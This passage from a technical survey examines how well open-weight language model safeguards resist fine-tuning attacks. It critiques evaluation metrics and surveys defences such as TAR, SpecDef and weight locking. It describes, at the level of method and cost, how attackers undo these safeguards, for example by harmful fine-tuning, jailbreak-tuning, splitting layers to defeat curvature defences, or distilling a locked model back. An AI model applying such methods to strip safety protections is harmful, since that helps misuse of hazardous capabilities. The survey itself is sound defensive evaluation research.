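where general capability is the average accuracy on three ordinary tests. The tamper resistance integral is the area under this score over the whole attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed multiply the two parts at each checkpoint before integrating, because multiplying two separate areas could give a good result to a model that is safe early in the attack and capable only later. (The scores they publish lie between 0 and 1, so they must be averages over the attack, although the formula has no division by its length.)

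The study tested eleven models with four attacks that differ in their training text. Each attack ran for 500 steps, with a test of 100 fixed questions at release and every 100 steps after that.

| Model | Added defence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini-4K-Instruct | none | 0.358 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | none | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | latent adversarial training | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | none | 0.320 |
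| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | none | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | representation rerouting | 0.297 |
| Qwen3 4B | none | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | none | 0.277 |
| Gemma 2 2B | none | 0.212 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | none | 0.194 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | TAR | 0.145 |

Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's internal activations during safety training so that the model keeps behaving safely under attack. Representation rerouting scrambles the internal patterns that lead to harmful output.

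Two models without any added defence came out on top, and two of the three defended models ranked below undefended Llama 3.1. That would be a discouraging result for the defences if the integral measured durability alone, but it mixes durability with how much biology the model knew in the first place. Some invented figures show the effect:

| Model | Biology accuracy | General capability | Score |
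|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the biology, no safeguard | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.35 × 0.60 = 0.21 |
| Small model that never learned much biology | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 × 0.50 = 0.325 |
| Large model with a perfect safeguard | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45 |

The small model scores well above the knowledgeable one before anyone has attacked either. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that Phi-3 did well because of its synthetic training data, which would fit this explanation. That ranking is reasonable for someone who only wants to know how much hazardous knowledge an attacker could get out of a model, since a model that never learned the material and doesn't pick it up in 500 steps is safer. But judging whether a safeguard works requires comparing the defended model with the same model without the defence. Here the nearest undefended model was Llama 3.1, while the defended ones were versions of Llama 3.

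The integral also penalizes a model that loses its general capability under attack. If an attack leaves a model with 30% on biology and 10% on general tests, the score is (1 − 0.30) × 0.10 = 0.07, which is low even though the attacker has ended up with a useless model. Dahlgren and Muhamed do this on purpose, because they define tamper resistance as both resisting the attack and keeping general capability during it. A defence like CTRAP, which is meant to make general capability collapse under harmful fine-tuning, would therefore score poorly when it works as intended.

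### How far to trust the differences

The scores for latent adversarial training and undefended Llama 3.1 differ by 0.005. When Dahlgren and Muhamed repeated the attacks on Llama 3.1 with half the batch size, its score changed by 0.022, more than four times as much. With 100 questions, a model that gets 65% right on biology has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points, which moves the score by roughly 0.06 if general capability is 0.60. Using the same questions for every model cancels some of this error, but probably not enough to support a ranking based on a difference of 0.005.

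Dahlgren and Muhamed found much the same ranking under all four attacks and concluded that the integral measures something intrinsic to the model. But the scores at release could also account for most of the ranking, in which case the choice of attack would matter little.

The paper gives two scores for the TAR model, 0.145 in its results table and 0.161 in its text. TAR ranks last either way, since the next lowest score is 0.194. TAR's average safety score of 0.917 is odder, because it implies about 8% accuracy on four-choice questions, where guessing would get 25%. Hossain and colleagues found that TAR's released model failed to give a letter in 22% of its answers to another multiple-choice test. The scoring program probably counts answers it cannot read as wrong, and therefore as safe. Capping the safety score at 0.75, the value for random guessing, would remove this effect.

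### How long the attack runs

Dahlgren and Muhamed motivate the integral with a model that stays safe for 400 steps and another that fails at step 50, although both end in the same state. Suppose each starts with a score of 0.5, drops to 0.2 at that step and stays there. Over 500 steps, the average scores are

(400 × 0.5 + 100 × 0.2) ÷ 500 = 0.44 and (50 × 0.5 + 450 × 0.2) ÷ 500 = 0.23

which is a clear difference. Over 5,000 steps they are 0.224 and 0.203. Nothing about the models has changed, but 4,600 steps in which both had already failed now make up most of the average. Papers that run attacks of different lengths therefore cannot compare their integrals.

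Subtracting the final level first, as Whitney and colleagues do with ε, solves this. The area above 0.2 is 0.3 × 400 = 120 for the first model and 0.3 × 50 = 15 for the second. The ratio is eight to one at 500 steps, 5,000 or any later stopping point.

Infrequent checks can also give the same score to models that differ in durability. With one check every 100 steps, a model whose safeguards fail at step 5 scores the same as one whose safeguards fail at step 95, because both models' safeguards are intact at release and have failed by the first check.

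Ehghaghi and colleagues also use an area in their work on jailbreaks. They divide the area under the curve of success rate against FLOPs by the total compute and call the result average efficiency. (Dividing once would give an average success rate, but the published figures are in risk per trillion FLOPs, so they apparently divided by compute a second time.) This measure is finite even when an attack never reaches 50% success. Under their gradient attack, it was 0.9 thousandths for ordinary Qwen3-4B and 2.1 thousandths for the safety-trained version, which agrees with the success rates after ten tries.

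But dividing by compute makes an attack that uses little compute look strong even if it rarely works. On Qwen3-8B, attack strings carried over from a small model had an average efficiency of 4.9, compared with 2.1 for the direct attack on the safety-trained model. The carried-over strings succeeded on 15% of requests, and the direct attack succeeded on 67%.

### Linear and logarithmic axes

Viering and Loog (2021) point out in *The Shape of Learning Curves* that the ordinary area under the curve relies on the "curious assumption" that all sample sizes are equally likely. For an attack, this means assuming the attacker is as likely to stop at step 4,937 as at step 12. On a linear axis of 5,000 steps, 90% of the weight falls after step 500.

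A logarithmic axis moves the weight towards the start. AutoDL, a contest for programs that train models without human help, gave each program 20 minutes per dataset and let it submit predictions as often as it liked. As Liu, Pavao and colleagues (2022) explain in *Winning solutions and post-challenge analyses of the ChaLearn AutoDL challenge 2019*, the organisers wanted programs that did well quickly, so they scored the area on a stretched time axis. With effort *c* in place of time and *N* for the total length, it is:

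position on the axis = log(1 + *c*/*c*₀) ÷ log(1 + *N*/*c*₀)

The constant *c*₀ sets where the stretching begins, and the 1 in the formula lets the axis include zero effort. The contest set *c*₀ to 60 seconds and *N* to 1,200 seconds, so the first minute made up 5% of the time but got 23% of the weight.

Applying this to the two models above, with *c*₀ at 25 steps, gives:

| Axis | Length | Fails at step 400 | Fails at step 50 |
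|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 500 | 0.440 | 0.230 |
| Linear | 5,000 | 0.224 | 0.203 |
| Logarithmic | 500 | 0.479 | 0.308 |
| Logarithmic | 5,000 | 0.360 | 0.262 |

Lengthening the test shrinks the difference between the models much less on the logarithmic axis, but the scores then depend on *c*₀. Over 5,000 steps, they would be 0.41 and 0.34 if *c*₀ were 1 step, and 0.29 and 0.22 if it were 250 steps.

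Attacks that take few steps may not deserve the extra weight, since the difference between 50 steps and 400 may matter less to a real attacker than the difference between 5,000 and 500,000. Any area under the curve is in effect an average over attackers with different budgets, and the choice of axis is a guess about how those budgets are distributed. It seems better to state that guess and weight the curve accordingly.

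### Curves that cross

The axis matters most when one safeguard is better at low effort and another at high effort. Suppose model C's harmful score rises from 0.25 to 0.45 after 20 steps and stays there, while model D's stays at 0.25 for 400 steps and then jumps to 0.65. Over 1,000 steps, C has the lower average on a linear axis (0.446 against 0.490), but D does on a logarithmic axis (0.345 against 0.418, with *c*₀ at 25). The choice of threshold can also reverse the ranking. At a threshold of 0.40, C fails after 20 steps and D after 400, but at 0.50 only D fails.

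Both curves are needed to see that C gives better protection against a patient attacker and D against a hurried one.

The learning curves of ordinary algorithms often cross. Viering and Loog describe a comparison of logistic regression with decision trees in which the curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets, usually with the simpler method ahead on small samples. They warn that a crossing is easy to miss if the largest sample is too small. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves, tests how crossing affects a common way of choosing an algorithm, in which all the candidates are trained on a little data, the weakest are dropped and the rest get more. It reports that this method almost always found the best or second-best of five algorithms whose curves rarely crossed, but did so less often for five whose curves crossed a lot. A developer who screens safeguards with short attacks and tests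 only the survivors thoroughly also risks discarding the most durable one early.

How often recovery curves cross is much less clear, since few researchers have plotted them.

### The worst-case envelope

So far each model has had one curve, but an attacker can choose among attacks. The worst-case envelope takes the most successful attack at each level of effort:

E(*c*) = the highest H(*c*) among the attacks tested whose general score is still at least *F*

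*H* is the harmful score and *F* is the floor on general capability. The floor has to apply to each attacked model separately. Otherwise the envelope could combine one model's harmful score with another's general capability, and no attacker would have a model with both.

The envelope should also never fall as effort grows, because an attacker can always use a copy saved earlier in the attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed saw some models partly regain their safety or capability partway through an attack. A temporary recovery of safety shouldn't count in the safeguard's favour.

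The order of the calculation matters. With a safety score, such as one minus the harmful score, the worst case is the lowest value. Take two attacks on the same model, both of which leave its general capability intact:

| Steps | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50 to 400 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 400 to 500 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average over 500 steps | 0.365 | 0.440 | 0.335 |

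Reporting the smaller of the two areas gives 0.365. The area under the envelope is lower, at 0.335, because an attacker with 200 steps would use attack 1 and an attacker with 500 would use attack 2. Averaging over the attacks, as TamperTest does, gives about 0.40, which corresponds to an attacker who picks one at random.

The area under the envelope is at most the smallest area under any single attack's curve, because the envelope takes the lowest score across all attacks at each level of effort. The two areas are equal only if one attack produces the lowest score at practically every level of effort.

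Thresholds don't have this problem. The envelope first reaches the recovery threshold at the same amount of compute or data as the single attack that needs the least to reach it, so a researcher can take the worst case before or after finding the crossing.

The envelope, like a single recovery curve, needs a new search for settings at each level of effort. Viering and Loog give the same advice for learning curves. The best settings can depend strongly on the size of the training set, so tuning them once gives a curve that is worse than it should be, which makes the safeguard look more durable than it is. The envelope also needs a common unit of effort, usually FLOPs, if a step takes more compute in one attack than in another.

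### Missing attacks and lucky scores

Adding an attack to the test set can raise the envelope of harmful scores but never lower it. Since no one can test every attack, the measured envelope is at or below the true one, and the measured compute or data needed to undo a safeguard is at or above the true minimum. If one attack succeeds in 400 steps, then 400 steps are enough, but if ten attacks all fail to reach the threshold in 1,600 steps, an eleventh might still reach it in 50.

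*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* also defines a guarantee against one attack separately from a guarantee against every attack in a family.

Hossain and colleagues tested one more variant of a fine-tuning attack in a side experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Increasing the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the attack's best harmfulness rating from about 0.63 to about 0.7.

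Possible attacks also go beyond fine-tuning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) asks for worst-case analysis to cover everything someone could do to the weights, including pruning them, merging the model with another and training a second model on its outputs. It treats ordinary tests of a model's answers as only a lower limit on the worst-case risk. Casper and colleagues list the choice of modifications for worst-case estimates as an open question. Some attacks need no training, so the envelope starts at zero steps. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used such attacks to raise success rates against safeguarded models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

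Noise in the tests makes the worst of many attacks look more harmful than it is. Suppose 40 attacks on a model all lead to a true harmful score of 0.50, and the researcher measures each with a 100-question test. The standard error is 0.05, and the highest of 40 independent measurements is on average about 2.2 standard errors above the true score, so the reported worst case would be around 0.61. With 868 questions it would be about 0.54. The bias is smaller if every attack is tested on the same questions, because the measurement errors are then correlated, but it doesn't disappear. For a safety score, where the worst case is the minimum, the bias makes the reported value too low.

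A researcher can avoid most of this by choosing the worst attack with one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

An attacker who gets a more harmful model from a lucky random seed can keep that model, whereas a lucky test score doesn't make a model more harmful. The best of several seeds therefore belongs in the envelope, provided it still scores high on fresh questions.

A wide search with a small test can make a safeguard look weaker than it is, and a narrow search makes it look stronger. We have no reason to expect these errors to cancel.

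### The worst case in TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues' TamperBench is the broadest attempt so far to take a worst case over many attacks. Its nine kinds of attack include fine-tuning on harmful examples, fine-tuning on harmless text, training in another language and disturbing the model's internal representations while it answers. Training length was one of the settings searched, up to 1,024 steps. Each model's worst case is its highest rating across the nine kinds of attack.

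They also report the average over the malicious attacks, as a rough sign of how much searching an attacker would have to do. The two summaries can give different impressions:

| Model | Average over malicious attacks | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before its post-training | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-4B after its post-training | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| The same with the CRL defence | 0.85 | 0.87 |

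Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, seems to have made the typical attack on Qwen3-4B less effective but only slightly weakened the best one. The worst-case figure, which reflects the best attack, applies to an attacker who can copy a working method, while the average may be closer for one who has to find a method alone.

Jailbreak-tuning attacks, which train the model to comply with requests framed in a particular way, produced the highest rating on 14 of the 21 models. Their average rating was 0.84, slightly above the 0.82 for ordinary harmful fine-tuning. The worst-case ratings for undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were all between 0.86 and 0.90. Larger size gave no protection in preliminary tests, where Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 and the 8-billion-parameter version reached 0.83 under the same type of attack.

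Small models looked more resistant, mostly because they were less capable. The smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 under malicious attacks and the 8-billion-parameter base model averaged 0.84, although they refused about equally often (12% and 10%). The small model's harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing. An area under a harmfulness curve would have the same flaw as the TamperTest integral.

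Lowering the floor to allow a 20% loss of general capability instead of 10% raised the worst-case harmfulness ratings further, especially for two of the Qwen3 models. With no floor, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B under one attack scored 18% on the general test, down from 59%. That test tracked other general skills well, such as mathematics and following instructions, but changes in its scores were unrelated to changes on a test of biology research skills. A model that stays above the floor may therefore still have lost the skills a biological attacker needs.

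Rankings of defences have changed under this kind of testing. An earlier abstract from Hossain and colleagues named Triplet as a leading defence. In the current version, what appears to be the same defence, now called CRL, performs much like the undefended model under malicious attacks.

TamperBench's worst case is close to a single point on the envelope, at a budget of about 1,000 steps, so it leaves out what happens with a weaker attacker. A side experiment by Hossain and colleagues suggests that this can matter. Against an attack of at most 64 steps with only 2% harmful data, a tuned version of the defence Booster cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but harmfulness was at least 0.82 under the full-strength attack. The attacks differ in their data as well as their length, so the results don't lie on one recovery curve, and we can't tell from them how much effort it takes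 to defeat the defence.

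## What theory can guarantee about recovery time

No test can include every attack, so testing can only put an upper limit on the compute and data needed for recovery. A developer would rather have a lower limit, such as a proof that every attack on the model needs at least 100,000 steps, because that would also cover attacks nobody has thought of. Several research teams worked on lower limits in 2026, and most of their theorems show why such a proof is hard to get.

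### Hitting time

The recovery time that Rosati, Carbo and colleagues use in their proofs is a hitting time, the moment when a changing quantity first reaches a given level:

hitting time = the smallest *t* at which E[loss after *t* updates] ≤ ε

An attack succeeds when the loss on the attacker's data reaches ε, and E is the average over the attack's random choices, such as the order of the examples. The loss must start above ε, so every attack needs at least one update. An attack is defined by the weights it trains, its optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates), its step size and its method of sampling data.

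A certificate is a lower bound on the hitting time, calculated from some property of the released model. An attack-relative certificate covers a single recipe, while a robust certificate covers a family of recipes and so cannot exceed the hitting time of the fastest one. A certificate of one update is uninformative because every attack needs at least one.

The difference shows up even in a model with one parameter, θ, whose output is simply θ. Suppose the attacker wants an output of 1, the loss is ½(θ − 1)², and the developer releases the model at θ = 0, where the loss is 0.5. The attack succeeds when the loss reaches 0.005, which is when θ reaches 0.9. With a step size of γ, each update closes a fraction γ of the remaining distance, so it multiplies the loss by (1 − γ)². The hitting time is therefore

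log(starting loss ÷ ε) ÷ (−2 log(1 − γ)), rounded up

With γ = 0.1, this is 4.605 ÷ 0.211 = 21.9, so recovery takes 22 steps. With γ = 0.5, it is 4.605 ÷ 1.386 = 3.3, so recovery takes 4 steps.

The formula gives the exact number of steps needed at each step size, which is 22 at a step size of 0.1. But "at least 22 steps" is a certificate only against an attacker who uses a step size of 0.1 or less. If the family of attacks includes a step size of 0.5, the certificate can be no higher than 4, and if it includes 1, the first update reaches the target and the certificate is useless. Measured scores also depend on the step size. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) rates unlearned models by how slowly gradient descent relearns the deleted data. Its step size, chosen after tests of different values, balances sensitivity against computing time, but a score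 at one step size still describes only one attack.

### Curvature and the learning rate

Large steps work in the one-parameter model but can ruin a large network because of curvature, which is how fast the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. Where the slope changes quickly, a large step overshoots the low point and can end at a higher loss on the other side. Optimization theory uses a constant *L* that is at least as large as the sharpest curvature. Gradient descent makes steady progress at learning rates (step sizes) up to 1/*L*. It can oscillate at rates between 1/*L* and 2/*L* and diverge at rates above 2/*L*.

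Suppose a model has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and its loss is ½(100*a*² + *b*²). The attacker only needs to correct *b*, which is 1 away from its target. The curvature of 100 in the direction of *a* limits the safe learning rate to 1/100, so each step removes only 1% of the error in *b*. Reducing the loss from *b* from 0.5 to 0.005 therefore takes 230 steps. If the curvature for *a* were 1, one step would be enough. A defender can therefore slow an attack by adding steep directions, as long as the attacker uses one learning rate for the whole model.

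Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, build a defence on this idea. They start from two classical results, in which *D* is the distance from the released weights to the solution:

| Method | Goal | Number of steps *k* | What the proof shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | a gradient no larger than ε at some step | *k* ≥ (*L* × *D*)² ÷ ε² | this many steps suffice |
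| Nesterov's accelerated method | a loss within ε of the minimum | *k* ≥ √(2*L* × *D*² ÷ ε) − 1 | this many steps suffice |

The proofs show that the "≥" formulas give training lengths at which an attack is sure to succeed, although the paper's appendix calls them lower bounds. An attack may succeed much earlier. At a learning rate of 1/*L*, each step of gradient descent cuts the loss by at least the squared size of the gradient divided by 2*L*. The cuts cannot total more than the gap between the starting loss and the minimum, so after *k* steps the smallest gradient so far is at most √(2*L* × gap ÷ *k*). The gap is at most *L* × *D*² ÷ 2. Substituting that value, setting the result equal to ε and solving for *k* gives the first formula.

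For example, the loss 50θ² has a curvature of 100, and one step from θ = 1 at a learning rate of 1/100 reaches the minimum. But the first formula gives 10,000 steps with ε = 1, and the second gives 19 with ε = 0.5.

Nesterov's setting does have a true lower bound, since no method using only gradients can have a better worst-case rate. But the bound applies to the hardest loss with a given curvature, and an attacker faces one particular loss that may be much easier. Greater curvature can even help the attacker. When Rosati, Zeng and colleagues raised the curvature moderately and attacked with Muon, a recent optimizer, the average number of steps to 60% on WMDP-Bio fell from 316 to 140 at the highest learning rate they tried. The three runs varied a lot, but there was no sign of the slowdown that a lower bound would require.

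### SpecDef and its limit

The defence, SpecDef, works on singular values, which measure how strongly a weight matrix stretches its input in different directions. It multiplies the largest ones in a few layers by a large number and adds layers that cancel the effect, so the model's outputs stay the same. This step does have a lower bound behind it, as the largest curvature of the loss is at least a product that includes the matrix's largest singular value. The bound is weak if the other factors in the product align badly with the matrix.

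SpecDef works well in ordinary use. With a multiplier of 10,000 on an unlearned version of Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning on biology questions ruined the model within about 20 steps at all five learning rates tested. Every earlier defence failed once the researchers varied the learning rate. Scores on general tests changed by a point or less, even with far larger multipliers. Modifying ten layers of gpt-oss-20b took under 15 seconds.

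The same paper then proves that this kind of defence cannot stop an informed attacker. Under standard assumptions (bounded inputs, and other components that amplify signals only to a limited degree), weight matrices are the only place where a defender can raise curvature without limit. But an attacker can replace each layer with *k* layers and spread a large singular value across them, which reduces a largest value of *M* to the *k*th root of *M*. A value of a million falls to 1,000 with two layers, 100 with three and 10 with six. This restores fast training but makes the model larger in proportion to *k*.

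This favors the attacker, because multiplying the singular values by another factor of ten requires only about one more added layer per original layer, if the attacker needs to bring them down to 10. The researchers tested this on a small model, SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, whose refusals ordinary fine-tuning undid within 10 steps. Applying SpecDef to every layer raised the model from 360 million parameters to 876 million. The attacker then needed about 4 times that many parameters for a multiplier of 100,000, 6 times for a million and 10 times for ten million. However, the paper's parameter totals for the last case, 876 million and 4.99 billion, give a factor of 5.7, as do its memory figures. The tenfold count may treat some layers differently. Each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7, so even an attack that needed 100 steps would take only about 13 minutes.

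The theorem gives a number of extra layers that is enough for the attacker, so it too sets an upper bound on the resources the attacker needs. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues argue that less demanding attacks are unlikely, but they don't prove it, and they acknowledge that an attacker could more directly cancel the layers SpecDef inserts.

### Accidents and determined attackers

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues distinguish a safety regime, in which nobody is trying to undo the safeguards, from a security regime, in which someone is. People who fine-tune a model for harmless reasons can weaken its refusals by accident. They mostly use a standard optimizer with standard settings and have no reason to restructure the network, so a guarantee against a few common fine-tuning recipes has some value. A determined attacker can use any recipe, including ones that change the model first, so a guarantee is useful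 in the security regime only if it covers all of them. The researchers claim practical value for SpecDef only in the safety regime.

Even there, SpecDef has the drawback of blocking training on any data. It prevents someone from accidentally removing the model's refusals while adapting it to summarise legal documents, but it also prevents the adaptation. The researchers hope later versions will slow only harmful training. In the security regime, they expect even a large increase in training cost to deter only attackers with little skill or money.

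### Removing the information

A different hope is that a model which no longer contains the harmful information must be slow to recover it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues test this idea with mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing tells about another. It is zero when the two are independent. It can apply to safeguards in two ways:

- between the weights and a harmful dataset, which is zero if the developer filtered out the whole dataset before training and nothing else depends on it
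- between the model's internal representation and the right answers, which is zero if nobody could do better than guessing from that representation, as unlearning aims to achieve

Neither guarantees slow recovery. For the first, they return to the one-parameter model and train it before release on a stream of examples with a step size of 0.1. The harmful example has a label of either +1 or −1, with equal chance, and the harmless ones all have a label of 0. The attacker then fine-tunes on the harmful example, also at 0.1, until the loss is 0.005:

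| Training before release | What the weight reveals about the label | Starting loss | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw the harmful example | nothing | 0.5 | 22 |
| Saw it, then ten harmless ones | everything | 0.466 | 22 |
| Saw it last | everything | 0.405 | 21 |

In the last row, the harmful example has moved the parameter to +0.1 or −0.1, and ½ × (1 − 0.1)² = 0.405. This saves the attacker exactly one step of fine-tuning. Each harmless example then shrinks the parameter by a tenth, to about 0.035 after ten examples. An attacker could still read the label from the parameter's sign without any training, but fine-tuning takes as many steps as on a model that never saw the harmful example. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues also moved a fixed block of training data to different points in the training of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Recovery tended to be faster when the block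 came later.

For the second kind of information, take a model that outputs *a* × *x*, where the input *x* is +1 or −1 and the right answer is *x*. If the developer releases it at *a* = 0, the output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the answer. One update with a step size of 1 sets *a* to 1 and makes every answer right. The model recovers this fast because the input already contains everything the task needs, and the developer removed only the last connection. Similarly, a model that has never seen a document on a dangerous topic may have learned most of what it needs from ordinary science.

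Two models can also behave identically and still train at different speeds. Suppose a model's output is *a* × *b* × *x*, and one release has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 while another has *a* = 0 and *b* = 0. Both always output 0. One step of size 1 takes the first model to the right answer. The second never moves under gradient descent, because each parameter's gradient is multiplied by the other parameter, which is zero. Its hitting time is infinite for that attack, but gradient descent would change the model if the attacker first moved *b* slightly away from zero.

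Large networks contain many such pairs of weights, where a developer or an attacker can multiply one group by α and divide the other by α without changing any output. Under plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to dividing the first group's learning rate by α² and multiplying the second's by α². With α = 8, both factors are 64. Rescaling leaves the information unchanged, so a certificate based only on information can't guarantee a longer recovery time than that of the fastest version. Because of the model that recovers in one step, such a certificate can guarantee at most one update at zero information.

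The effect is large in practice. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues taught BERT-Tiny to sort news into four topics and then scrubbed its knowledge of two of them. One scrubbed model took 280 steps to relearn the topics, and a rescaled copy with identical outputs took 25. A baseline model that had never trained on the news topics took 75 on average. The anamnesis index divides a model's relearning time by the baseline's. By this measure, the original scrubbed model scores 3.7 and the rescaled copy 0.33. The first score suggests that the unlearning worked, and the second suggests that much of the knowledge was still there. This comparison used a single random seed, and the baseline was much worse at the two topics that weren't scrubbed. The researchers found a similar effect on much larger models trained on filtered data.

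In another experiment, they attached a small classifier to a frozen Pythia-160M and released it with an output of zero, so it held no information about the topics. They shrank one of its fixed matrices by a scale *s* and then trained a single other matrix at a learning rate of 0.1, with everything else frozen:

| Scale *s* | Effective learning rate | Median steps to 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
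| 0.25 | 0.00625 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 0.00025 | 51 |
| 0.02 | 0.00004 | 306 |
| 0.015 | 0.0000225 | more than 500 |

The scale *s* affects training only through the learning rate, so an attacker who raises the rate to 0.1 ÷ *s*² gets exactly the same run as with *s* = 1. At the smallest scale in the table, the classifier appears to resist 500 steps of training only because the rate was not raised in this way.

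Flat regions of the loss have a similar weakness. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) argues for using plateaus, where the loss hardly changes, to protect against fine-tuning. After relearning with 60 examples, Zephyr-7B scored 63% on WMDP-Bio when protected by a standard unlearning method alone, and 36% when the researchers' method was added. The addition clearly improved protection against this attack, but Rosati, Zeng and colleagues expect simple flattening to fail because an attacker can safely take larger steps where the loss is flat.

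None of this makes filtering or unlearning useless, as Rosati, Carbo and colleagues acknowledge. Both can raise the starting loss or leave the network harder to train. Proving that they do would require an upper bound on the progress any permitted attack can make at each step. The paper's trainability theorem instead shows that if the gradients stay strong enough throughout, some number of steps is sure to be enough for the attacker. If no update can move the weights by more than *r* and every recovered model is at least *D* away from the starting weights, the attack needs at least *D* ÷ *r* updates. However, the attacker chooses *r* and can lower this minimum by making *r* larger.

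### Making each step dearer

The compute for an attack is the number of steps multiplied by the compute per step. Defences based on curvature or information are designed to increase the number of steps. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, mainly try to increase the compute per step. Running a model needs only a forward pass, in which the chip can discard each layer's intermediate results once the next layer has used them. Training has to keep those results for the backward pass or recalculate them. A very deep, thin network therefore needs few resources to run for its size, but many to train.

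The DLR-Lock method replaces each feed-forward block of a language model (one of its two main kinds of component) with a stack of about 140 thin layers that together have roughly as many parameters as the block. The defender trains each stack to copy the block it replaces, then trains all the stacks together to match the original model's outputs.

Sakamoto and colleagues avoided locking models with rescaling tricks because an attacker can detect and reverse them with almost no effort. They also decided against searching for weights that are hard to train, which is self-defeating because the defender has to find them by training. When they tested such a search on a small digit-recognition network, they tried 29 strengths of the penalty for being easy to train and three learning rates. No run reached weights that were both hard to train and faithful to the original, although rescaling shows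 that such weights exist.

Sakamoto and colleagues also reject defences that rely on keeping secret how they work. *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (2026) concentrates pretraining in a small part of the network and keeps secret which part it is, so that outsiders who train all the weights get unstable results. Sakamoto and colleagues object that an attacker might find the hidden part from statistics such as the size of the weights. They also point out that both the protected and unprotected models scored close to chance on two-choice questions, which makes it hard to tell whether the protection damaged the model.

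Under their strict definition of success, a lock has a factor κ if, for every task and every target performance, the most efficient way of adapting the locked model takes at least κ times as many GPU-hours as the most efficient way of adapting the original. GPU-hours spent on failed trials are included. They assume that the attacker knows the method and sees all the weights, but has far less compute than it would take to pretrain an equivalent model or distil one from the locked model's outputs.

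They prove something much narrower. For an attacker who fine-tunes in the ordinary way and stores every intermediate result, κ is at least proportional to the width of the model divided by the width of the thin layers. That ratio is 32 for their models, though the theorem leaves out a constant factor. The proof also assumes that both models need the same number of tokens to reach the target, and that a chip's speed is proportional to the size of the batch that fits in its memory. The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who recalculates the intermediate results instead of storing them, which takes about 8 FLOPs per parameter per token instead of 6, an increase of only a third.

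The measured cost is higher, partly because the locked models also learn more slowly. The table shows how many times more the locked model needs to reach its own best loss on Wikipedia text than the original needs to reach the same loss:

| Model | Tokens | FLOPs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4.8 | 6.4 | 109 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10.0 | 13.3 | 189 |
| Pretrained by the team, 0.6B | 2.5 | 3.3 | 62 |
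| Pretrained by the team, 1.7B | 3.1 | 4.2 | 48 |
| Pretrained by the team, 8B | 2.4 | 3.1 | 40 |

The FLOP figures are a lower bound for this kind of fine-tuning because they don't account for how slowly the hardware runs. The GPU-hour figures come from unoptimized code, and Sakamoto and colleagues acknowledge that they overstate the GPU time an attacker with better software would need. O'Brien and colleagues' attack on a model similar in size to the 8B model took 34 GPU-hours on H200 chips, which cost $234 at $6.88 an hour. If the 8B ratios carried over, the cost would rise to between about $700 and $9,400.

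The number of extra tokens needed depends on the task. On harmful instructions, the locked models needed 1.9 to 3.2 times as many tokens as the originals, although the team measured only the loss, not whether the answers were harmful. On a simple task, judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, the locked and original 1.7B models both reached 90% accuracy in 29 steps. The locked 8B model took 164 steps, compared with 174 for the original. Locking still made the runs take 15 to 29 times as long. Because the lock makes each step slower, the attacker cannot avoid the slowdown by picking a better learning rate.

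Locking also makes models less capable for ordinary users. Qwen3-8B fell from 73.0% to 58.1% on MMLU after locking, a drop of about a fifth and twice the loss Hossain and colleagues allow an attack to cause. The 1.7B version lost 7 points and the 0.6B version lost 3.5. Longer distillation restored the smallest model's original performance on Wikipedia text, so a developer could probably reduce the loss by distilling for longer. The team's own models lost less, but they scored near chance on MMLU before locking, so their scores had little room to fall.

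The main threat to the lock is an attacker who reverses the process by training ordinary blocks to copy the deep stacks. Sakamoto and colleagues find that this takes about as much compute as the locking did, and conclude that the amount is not small. But locking the 0.6B model took only 6.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. At the chip speed O'Brien and colleagues reached in pretraining, that is about 3 GPU-hours on the cheaper H100, or $9 at $2.95 an hour, though the deep stacks would probably use much less of the chip's capacity. The compute grows with the size of the model, and the attacker needs text similar to the developer's own, although Sakamoto's team locked Qwen3 with a public collection of web text. An attacker who unlocks a model once can also share it with everyone else.

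## Stress tests of safeguards added after pretraining

No theorem yet sets a useful lower limit on the compute and data needed to undo a safeguard, so most of what researchers know about published defences comes from attacking them. Developers usually add these defences to a model that has already learned what the defence is meant to hide. Several teams have retested such models, changing settings that the original tests kept fixed, such as the order of the training examples, the learning rate or the length of the attack. Most of the defences then failed much sooner than the original tests suggested.

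### How TAR works

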